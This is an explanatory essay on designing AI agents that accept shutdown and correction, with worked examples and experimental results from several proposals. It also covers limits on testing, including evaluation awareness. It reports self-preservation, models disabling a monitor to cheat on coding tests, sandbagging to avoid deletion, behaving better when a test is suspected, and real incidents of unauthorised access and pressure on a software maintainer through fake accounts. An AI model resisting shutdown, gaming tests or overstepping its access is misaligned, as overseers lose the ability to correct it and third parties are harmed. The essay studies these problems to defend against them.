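An agent that defers to people only because it is unsure what they want may stop deferring once it becomes confident. Several researchers have therefore looked for designs under which an agent accepts correction even when it is confident and wrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave this property its name. In their sense, a corrigible system goes along with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. As Thorstad lists their requirements, a corrigible agent

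1. tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off,
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them,
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as it changes.

The fourth requirement covers agents that rewrite themselves or build new ones, since an obedient agent is of little use if its successor is disobedient. Soares and colleagues concentrated on the simpler task of writing a utility function for an agent with a single shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should have no reason to prevent or cause a press. In 2015 they concluded that nobody had yet shown how to meet all their requirements, even for this simple case.

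### Making the agent indifferent to the button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI guarded by a person with a finger on a detonator. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

Let $U_X$ be the agent's ordinary utility function and $U_Y$ one that rewards a clean shutdown. The version on LessWrong's page *Utility indifference* adds a compensating term $\theta$ to the second:

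$$U = \begin{cases} U_X & \text{if nobody presses the button,} \\ U_Y + \theta & \text{if someone does,} \end{cases} \qquad \theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_X \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_Y \mid a].$$

Suppose that the agent can finish a task worth 100 if it keeps running, and that a clean shutdown is worth 10. The operators will press the button with probability 0.3 if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can also block the button or press it, and either costs 1. The right compensation is $\theta = 100 - 10 = 90$:

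| Compensation | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 99 | 9 |
| 90 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 150 | 118 | 99 | 159 |

The agent blocks the button if it gets no compensation and presses the button itself if it gets too much. If the compensation is exactly 90, the agent leaves the button alone, because blocking or pressing it would only lower its reward by 1.

According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the agent should also want to preserve the switch, but the compensating term does not make it want to. If the wire to the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 1, the agent expects a utility of 99 with the repair and 100 without it, so it leaves the wire broken.

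The term also removes any reason to build obedient successors. Suppose the agent builds an assistant that ignores the button, so that a press leads to a messy outcome worth −50 instead of 10. The compensation rises to 150 and the total is still 100. If an obedient assistant would be slightly harder to build, the agent builds the disobedient one. In effect, the minus sign in front of $U_Y$ cancels the loss from any damage the agent does to its own shutdown. The LessWrong page treats that minus sign as a warning and reports that an argument by Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein revealed a flaw in this version.

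Estimating the compensation can also give the agent an incentive to cause button presses. Suppose the task is equally likely to be worth 140 or 60, and designers set the compensation to the average result in cases where nobody presses the button. If the agent gets the operators to press only when the result is bad, the remaining cases are all worth 140, so the compensation raises the bad cases to 140 as well. This increases the agent's average from 100 to 140.

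In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a related idea, safe interruptibility, which aims to keep interruptions from changing what an agent learns to do. For example, a robot might earn 8 by sorting boxes indoors or 10 by carrying boxes outside, but operators stop it half the time when it goes outside, and it then earns nothing. SARSA learns from the actions the robot actually takes, so it values going outside at 5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Q-learning values going outside by the best action available there, which is still worth 10, so the interruptions make no difference. Orseau and Armstrong recommended Q-learning or a modified version of SARSA. However, Hudson (2026) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that their approach requires the agent's model of the world to leave out the agent itself and its shutdown signals. It therefore does not cover an agent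 that can work out where its off switch is and what the switch does.

### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which assumptions about an agent lead to trouble with the button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent with three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose that these options lead to a press with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9. The theorem states that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. It assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

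- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- Moving probability between prospects it is indifferent about makes no difference to it.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and predicts what it would choose next.
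- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

In outline, the proof is that an agent that prefers to keep running has a 0.7 probability of doing so if it leaves the button alone and 0.9 if it tries to prevent a press. By the third condition, it therefore prefers to try to prevent a press.

The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about whether the button is pressed, but another of Thornley's theorems shows that such agents would be rare. Suppose an agent can discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them, it can be indifferent about at most 6 of these pairs. In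 the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to interfere with the button.

An agent usually has to give up some utility to interfere with its shutdown button, but a patient agent will do so. For example, an agent might prefer 5 units of utility now and 9 later to 6 now and 6 later, and prefer 6 now and 6 later to 6 now followed by shutdown. By transitivity, it also prefers 5 now and 9 later to 6 now followed by shutdown, so it is willing to give up a unit now to prevent the button from being pressed later. Designers can't simply remove patience, because almost any useful work requires some.

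Utility indifference avoids the theorem by breaking the first condition, because the compensation changes with the agent's options. Thorstad thinks a well-behaved agent would break the last condition. For example, Thorstad's dog wants to eat something it finds on a walk, but when told to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. The theorem describes the agent's preferences before anyone asks it to stop. An agent that respects people's wishes would not be indifferent between obeying a request and avoiding it.

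Thornley considered training agents to dislike manipulating the shutdown button, but he doubts that developers could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, because the concept of manipulation is complicated. It has to cover an agent that avoids shutdown by deceiving its user, for example, but not one that avoids shutdown by doing good work. Thorstad replies that agents need this special training only if they are already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, which the theorem does not show.

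Tests of language models give Thorstad some support, since most models obey clear orders to stop. But obeying orders does not remove an agent's incentive to avoid receiving them, for example by hiding what it is doing from the people who would tell it to stop.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own remedy is to give up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines an agent as preferring one option to another if it always chooses the first, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley gives the example of someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. This behaviour isn't strange, but no assignment of a number to each flavour can represent it, because pistachio would have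 to equal two different numbers.

He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the agent's life from start to shutdown. The agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, but it never prefers a life of one length to a life of another, however much better one of them is.

In the real world an agent rarely chooses exactly how long it will run. Its actions usually change the probabilities of different lengths. Thornley proves that POST, combined with some other conditions, implies a rule he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent roughly maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. A test question from Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in this way, shows the effect. An agent is writing a speech and can spend some effort on delaying its shutdown:

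| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend effort on delay | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An ordinary maximiser delays shutdown because doing so raises its score from 6.0 to 6.5. A neutral agent compares the scores separately for each run length and finds that delay lowers both, so it does not delay shutdown.

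POST's main attraction is that it works almost regardless of what else the agent wants. An agent that preferred more paperclips when comparing lives of the same length would still not give anything up to stay on. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

The agent might fill its preference gaps to protect itself from a series of trades that would end with it paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley argues that it could instead avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but a designer only needs to know that an agent can do it.

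### Training agents to be neutral

An agent that could see everything relevant would have an optimal policy with no randomness, so training has to hide something from it. Thornley and colleagues have the agent repeat the same task many times with no memory of earlier attempts, and pay it less for a length it has already chosen often. They call this the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. In attempt $i$, the reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

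$$\lambda^{\,n - (i-1)/k} \cdot \frac{c}{m},$$

where $n$ counts the earlier attempts in which the agent chose the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect at that length, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Let $\lambda = 0.8$ and $k = 2$, and suppose that the agent chose the long run in its first two attempts. In the third, collecting everything earns 0.8 on another long run and $1/0.8 = 1.25$ on a short one. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible.

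*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reported early trials on simple agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) later trained neural networks to collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button delays shutdown. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same run length, to 1, for one that chooses between two lengths equally often. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. On new grids, networks trained the ordinary way had a neutrality of 0 and a usefulness of 0.64 to 0.67, depending on the learning algorithm. Those trained with DReST had a neutrality of about 0.75 and a usefulness of 0.74. The gain in usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choices kept the networks from memorising the training grids.

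The updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from June 2026, fine-tuned two language models on multiple-choice questions about how to do a task and whether to ask for more time. The researchers measured neutrality and usefulness on new questions of the same kind. The last column comes from questions like the one about the speech, which were unlike anything in the models' DReST training:

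| Model | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average probability of delaying shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 0.709 | 0.944 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.23 |

Both models ended well below 0.5 in the last column, so they had not simply become more random. On the same questions, delay was Qwen's most likely answer 59 per cent of the time before training and about 1 per cent afterwards. Llama overgeneralised and became less likely to delay shutdown even when delay would have improved the result at every length.

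These are small models answering written questions, and a 30 per cent chance of giving something up to delay shutdown is still far from neutrality. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Training cut how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent, which would still be too often for a dangerous agent. The researchers plan to test larger agents in more realistic environments.

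### What neutrality costs

An agent can get a perfect usefulness score in these experiments and still miss many of the coins it could have collected. Thorstad describes a grid in which pressing the button gives the agent time to reach more coins. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, a standard agent always takes the long run and collects 100, while a neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 50.5. Both have a usefulness of 1. Designers could widen this gap without limit by adding coins that only a long run can reach.

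Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. On this view, developers who overestimate the danger of shutdown resistance incur a high "safety tax" for protection they may not need.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness, which they would have to judge by the total number of coins. An agent that scored well on that total would prefer longer runs. They also rely on Thornley's argument that the loss should be smaller outside training. In the real world, almost any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so the agent doesn't have to pick a length at random. It behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes.

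That reply works better for the 50.5-coin example than for the general complaint. In the speech example, the agent still accepts an average of 6.0 when it could have had 6.5. Operators who want the longer run can extend it themselves, but they have to know that doing so would help. Nobody has yet measured how much a neutral agent loses in ordinary work.

Hudson raises a different problem, this one about safety. An agent ordered to shut down may still have a one-in-a-million chance of continuing to run. If it ignores the probabilities of running for different lengths of time, it gives that possibility as much weight as if it were certain, so it might spend its last moments preparing for a future in which the order fails.

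### Ranking safety above the task

Aran Nayebi takes another route in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starting from an impossibility result. The agent's environment contains three special features:

- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 forever;
- a tampering action that fixes every later reward at more than twice the normal maximum;
- catastrophic states in which the reward is nevertheless positive.

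Nayebi considers environments in which tampering increases an agent's reward and the reward function assigns catastrophes the wrong value. In these environments, an agent that maximises its total discounted reward has a reason to prefer catastrophe to shutdown, and tampering to ordinary work. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can make such an agent meet all the requirements for shutdown in every one of these environments. Because this conclusion follows mostly from the assumptions, it is more a precise statement of the problem than a discovery about reward functions in general.

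The proposed solution scores the agent on five separate things, from most to least important:

1. *Deference*: +1 if the agent waits for the human's decision, −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for any change in the probability that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, otherwise −1.
4. *Caution*: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, which discourages irreversible actions.
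5. *The task*: ordinary usefulness, which lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent maximises the weighted sum $\alpha_1 U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5 U_5$. The weights must fall from first to last and also satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest caution penalty that the designers want to outweigh the task. For $B = 1$ and $|c_{\min}| = 0.5$, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. Acting without waiting moves the deference score from +1 to −1 and so costs 20 points. The agent could gain at most 12 points on truthfulness, 5 on caution and 2 on the task, or 19 in all, so disobedience never pays. A lie costs 12 points and can gain at most 7.

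This sum is a single number, so the impossibility result cannot mean that every single-number score fails. The new score differs because it measures the agent's conduct directly, and its weights prevent task performance from outweighing that conduct.

With these weights, Nayebi proves that in a one-step version of the off-switch game, the best policy is always to wait, tell the truth and leave the switch working. This holds even if the human makes mistakes or knows less than the agent. Always waiting could lead to worse outcomes, as it did for the assistant with the file-deletion program, but Nayebi's agent can limit this by telling the human what it knows.

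An agent can obey its operators and still produce a bad outcome. Nayebi's proof that the human benefits on average assumes that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average, and that the human always switches the agent off when their evidence favours shutdown. Overworked or inattentive operators would not meet the second assumption.

The guarantee weakens gradually if a network learns the five scores imperfectly. With the weights above, the probability of a failure is at most 3.2 times the total error, so an error of 0.01 points allows a failure rate of up to 3.2 per cent. Another theorem extends this kind of bound to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents. Nayebi also proves that no general method can check whether any given agent will ever break the rules after an attacker has modified it. The hard part is still defining honesty, caution and a working switch so that the learned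 scores are right in new situations.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

An agent that is forbidden to refuse shutdown has a reason to stop shutdown requests from arriving, while an agent that is rewarded for shutting down has a reason to provoke them. Hudson's *corrigibility transformation*, first published in October 2025, is meant to avoid both problems. Its first step is to let the agent refuse any update, including a shutdown or a new goal, without losing reward. The agent then has no reason to put effort into blocking the channel through which updates arrive.

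The transformation then replaces the agent's reward. For each action, the agent receives the return it would expect under its original goal if it refused all updates, whether or not it does refuse. It also gets a small bonus $\delta$ for choosing to accept them. If $Q(s, a_0)$ is that expected return for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and refusing updates, the new reward is

$$R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot [\text{the agent accepts updates}].$$

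The agent gets this reward as soon as it chooses, before it carries out the action, and it counts no later reward. Suppose that an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and that it could first make a detour to disable the tile. With $\delta = 1$, its options might have these values:

| Action | Original goal, refuse | Original goal, accept | New goal, refuse | New goal, accept |
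|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight across | 20 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| Disable the tile first | 16 | 16 | 16 | 17 |

Under its original goal, the agent goes straight across and refuses any request. If designers removed the option to refuse, it would make the detour, because its reward would be 16 instead of 5. Under the new goal, it goes straight across and accepts any request. It also has no reason to provoke a request, since it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, even if none comes.

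Hudson proves that until an update arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have under its original goal. The result covers almost any goal except one that values its own survival for its own sake. The agent also has no reason to tamper with its reward, because any change would come too late to affect the reward for its action. Like MONA, the method rewards each action at once, but it bases the reward on the agent's own forecast rather than an overseer's judgement of the action. It therefore protects against a bad original goal only by making it possible to replace that goal.

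Hudson tested the method on small networks in a grid with two shutdown tiles, only one of which was an official channel. When only the official tile was active, it sent a shutdown request nine times in ten, and the transformed agents shut down in 92 per cent of 64 training runs. Ordinary agents did so in 8 per cent. Agents that could not refuse disabled the tile in 80 per cent of runs. In another grid, agents collected fruit and could receive a new goal that valued only ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted 98 per cent of these updates and the ordinary ones 5 per cent. A large bonus for each update worked almost as well, but it led agents to neglect ripe fruit to seek out updates.

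The experiment with language models changed only the prompt. Three models had to pass programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected them planning to cheat. When the prompt simply told them to pass the tests and said that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When Hudson described the transformed goal to them instead, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time and almost never tried to hide their reasoning, though they still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases. Clear instructions to accept shutdown had already worked on several models, so the result may show only that models follow a well-written prompt. Hudson expects that building the new goal into training would make it more robust, but has not tested this.

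Some of the method's conditions are hard to meet. The agent must forecast its own returns well, and designers must decide which channels count as official and who may use them. The agent can also still block updates in any way it can manage without losing reward. Hudson adds a penalty for creating successors that resist correction, but this assumes that designers already know which actions create them.

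### Choosing between the designs

The designs ask designers to get different things right:

| Design | What it offers | What designers must get right | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | No gain from blocking a press | The value of shutdown and the compensation | Mathematical analysis |
| Safe interruptibility | Interruptions do not distort learning | A model of the world without the agent or its switch | Theory and some experiments |
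| POST | No paying to change the time of shutdown | Randomness over run lengths that carries over to new situations | Trained grid agents and fine-tuned language models |
| Ranked utilities | The agent waits and keeps its switch working | Five scores and their weights | Proofs, with bounds for learning errors |
| Corrigibility transformation | No paying to prevent updates | Official channels and accurate forecasts | Trained grid agents and prompted language models |

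POST requires the least knowledge of human values, because developers can easily observe how long a run lasts, so it is a sensible choice where they distrust everything else about the agent's goals. The corrigibility transformation also covers changes of goal, without reducing performance before an update, but it relies more on the agent's forecasts. Ranked utilities are the only design here that scores honesty directly, which requires designers to define honesty.

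Some of these methods may help even if a trained network does not pursue the objective it was given. Hudson argues that training on the transformed reward would probably still produce corrigible behaviour, because that reward is always higher for accepting an update than for refusing one. DReST similarly rewards the desired behaviour whether or not the network has anything like a goal.

None of the designs gives the agent a reason to repair a broken shutdown button, although Soares and colleagues made this a requirement. A neutral agent will not sacrifice anything to make an early shutdown more or less likely. The transformed agent receives the same reward as it would by refusing updates, so it would only lose time by repairing the update channel. Nayebi's switch-access term, as written, penalises any change in the probability that the switch works, so it penalises repair as much as sabotage.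 Designers could make maintenance part of the agent's task, but it would then compete with everything else the agent is rewarded for. Otherwise people have to keep checking that the button works.

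## How far designers can anticipate a more capable agent

All of these designs require people to predict things about an agent that may plan better than they do, such as which channels it could use to block an update or which of its actions would create a successor. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had a similar difficulty when he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. An author would have to be as clever as the character to work out everything the character would do.

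### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky developed Vinge's remark into a general principle. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers played worse than it, so they could not have predicted all its moves. But they knew it would try to win, and the better they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed.

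Suppose an observer gives each of Deep Blue's legal moves a probability, and a second chess program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer predicts both programs' next moves identically but expects their games to end very differently. If Deep Blue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, it has probably found something the observer missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Operators who see a very capable agent do something odd therefore shouldn't assume it has made a mistake.

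Designers can predict that a more capable reward-maximiser will get more reward, but usually not how. In the traffic simulation, anyone could have predicted that a better agent would raise the average speed, but it was much harder to foresee that it would do so by parking cars on the ramp. Designers can also predict some intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, because they help with most goals.

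Such forecasts have limits. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no program can surprise them with a better one. Superior skill doesn't guarantee victory, as a standard chess engine that starts without its queen can lose to an ordinary player. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to people without machine aid, and a commenter on the page points out that someone could in theory work out Deep Blue's moves on paper. Designers can do the same much faster by running a copy of the agent. That shows what the agent does with the inputs they give it, but they still have to guess which inputs it will receive.

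### The best option nobody thought of

Designers usually choose a proxy reward by imagining ways to score well and checking that they like them. Let $X$ be the set of options the designers consider, and $Y$ the larger set the agent considers. They check that

$$\arg\max_{x \in X} \text{proxy}(x)$$

is a good outcome, but the agent chooses

$$\arg\max_{y \in Y} \text{proxy}(y).$$

If the second option is outside $X$ and its intended reward is low, it is an *unforeseen maximum*. For example, the designers might consider only a thousand of the million options the agent considers. If an option's score were unrelated to who thought of it, there would be a one in a thousand chance that the designers had considered the highest-scoring option.

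The Alignment Forum's page *unforeseen maximum* describes a case from 2009. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for finding ways to compress its sensory data, because he thought this would lead it to do science and make art. Science compresses data, since a short law can summarise many observations. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would do better to build a device that encrypts a long, regular string of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The string looks random until the AI receives the key and can compress it enormously. The AI could repeat this forever without learning anything about the universe.

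The page suggests that people miss such options partly because they search for plans that are both high-scoring and normal. An agent that maximises the proxy has no preference for normal plans. The problem may also stay hidden during development, when the agent has fewer options.

### Adding rules one at a time

An obvious response is to forbid each bad strategy as it appears. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* imagines programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy and who, at first, catch every bad plan before the AI carries it out. Suppose that each new rule subtracts 100 points from whatever it forbids. With some made-up scores, the story goes like this:

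| Rules and capability | Best option the AI can think of | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| No rules, weak AI | Tell jokes and take out the rubbish | 5 |
| No rules, stronger AI | Give people heroin | 60 |
| No heroin | Give people cocaine | 58 |
| No drug on a list | Invent a new drug | 57 |
| The AI may not force drugs on people | Pay people to do it | 55 |
| Nobody may force drugs on people | Advertise heroin | 40 |
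| The AI may not promote drugs | Tell jokes and take out the rubbish | 5 |
| Same rules, much stronger AI | Alter brains to flood themselves with opiates | 90 |

After the first ban, heroin scores −40, but the AI loses only two points by switching to cocaine. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why the replacement is so similar. The AI tried the forbidden strategy because it scored well, and similar strategies tend to score well for the same reason. In the second-to-last row, the AI behaves well and the programmers may think they have finished. By the last row, the AI has become capable enough to stop them from adding another rule.

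Douglas Lenat used the program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders, so Eurisko used warships as the tenders. The organisers changed the rules, and more than once the program found a similar strategy that the new rules allowed.

Arbital lists three conditions for this problem: the agent searches for whatever meets its criterion, the domain has too many options to check, and nobody has defined exactly what is valuable in it. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight works the same way. Chess has too many options for that, but winning is exactly defined, so the designer of a chess program doesn't have to keep adding to a list of forbidden positions.

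A commenter on Arbital's page doubts that any reasonable developer would build an AI that maximises a simple goal minus a list of penalties. Developers of language models mostly train them on many examples and written principles instead. A model that understands why people object to being forcibly given heroin will probably reject forcing cocaine on them without a separate rule. Arbital agrees that a single instruction would be enough if the agent's concept of a bad outcome covered every bad outcome. The disagreement is about whether advanced agents will search hard for whatever scores best, because such a search would find the gaps in a learned concept. Arbital recommends listing the strategies an agent may use rather than those it may not use, which leaves fewer gaps but excludes good ideas nobody has listed.

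### What undecidability rules out

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no program can correctly determine, for every agent, whether it will ever do harm. Designers therefore cannot rely on such a program instead of anticipating every strategy. The proof starts from Alan Turing's result on the *halting problem*, which is that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If one could, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite.

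Now take any program $T$ and input $I$, and build a machine that does two things in order:

1. It runs $T$ on $I$, without affecting the outside world.
2. It harms people.

The machine reaches the second step only if $T$ stops. A perfect harm-checker would therefore determine, for every $T$ and $I$, whether $T$ stops, which Turing proved impossible. For example, $T$ might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To classify that machine, the checker would have to determine whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

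Nayebi's version of the argument, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses an agent that takes a forbidden action if some program $P$ stops and otherwise does nothing. A method that could always determine whether an agent will ever break the rules could also determine whether any program $P$ stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve, so no such method exists. Nayebi extends the result to methods that use AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, such as debate between two AIs.

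These proofs rule out a single procedure that is right about every program over unlimited time, but they leave open proofs about particular programs. As *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out, an algorithm can still solve the halting problem for some inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues compare their problem to finding the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No algorithm can do this for every size. In 2016 about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved, but in 2024 a group of volunteers settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

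The definition of containment is also strict, because it requires a control system to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A system that ran only programs proved safe would block every harmful program, but also many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal proofs work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligent machine would run general programs and take the state of the world as its input. That is a serious practical objection, but it does not follow from the theorem. Designers can choose to build an agent that is easier to analyse. The harder part is probably defining harm mathematically and modelling the world accurately enough for a proof to apply to it.

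A time limit removes the undecidability. Running a program for a million steps is enough to find out whether it stops within that limit. But an agent's behaviour depends on what it observes. If each step can bring any of ten observations, 100 steps allow $10^{100}$ histories, too many to check one by one. Nayebi argues that a randomised method can check an agent efficiently over a limited number of steps. But if such a method relies on sampled runs, it can show only that failures are rare, so it has the same limits as ordinary testing.

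### What tests cannot separate

Two policies can act identically in every situation the testers try but differently in some other situation, and no analysis of the test results can tell them apart. For example, one might always be honest, while the other is honest only until a takeover has a 99 per cent chance of success. Testers cannot safely give the agent a real opportunity to take over, and the agent may recognise a fake one.

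Statistics helps with failures that occur at random. If a model passes 3,000 tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand runs, provided the tests are a random sample of the situations it will meet in use. But a model that fails once in 10,000 runs would still pass all 3,000 tests about three times in four, and if people then ran it a million times a day, it would fail about a hundred times a day.

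Tests are still evidence, because policies that behave the same in the tests are not all equally likely, as Thorstad's example of the two snakes suggests. But this reasoning relies on assumptions about how training generalises that may fail for a more capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

### Models that suspect a test

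If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, its behaviour in tests is not a representative sample of its behaviour in real use. Suppose it misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 5 per cent when it does not. If it suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of tests, it misbehaves in about 0.3 per cent of them. If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real uses, it misbehaves in about 4.5 per cent of those, about fifteen times the rate in testing.

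The 96 per cent figure comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. UK AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and reported that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The misbehaviour rates are invented, because nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much this model's suspicion changes its behaviour.

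Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring the effect. Investigators read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of transcripts with such a score:

| Model | Test awareness influenced a choice |
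|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The two organisations measured different things, since a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought. As cheema complains, Anthropic's figures also don't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The figures matter beyond the restricted Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards.

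*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Good results are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if it recognised the test. Anthropic drew this conclusion about its Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it chose not to report full results from a set of extreme scenarios because the model had often recognised them as tests.

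Reading the model's written reasoning catches only part of this. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. IAPS also describes a model that worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Tests can therefore understate a model's abilities as well as misrepresent how it is inclined to behave.

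Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing copies that should be equally suspicious, as in the experiments that taught two copies opposite beliefs about their grader. They can also monitor models in real use, but that is getting harder too. In May 2026, UK AISI predicted that the foundations of oversight would erode without effective intervention. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many properties that monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than expected.

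### Surprises outside the test

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some relevant ones, and the company did not discover the earliest incident, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

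In another evaluation, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), in the worst case the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed the test. Behaviour in the test alone cannot settle the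 question, because the models would behave better in either case.

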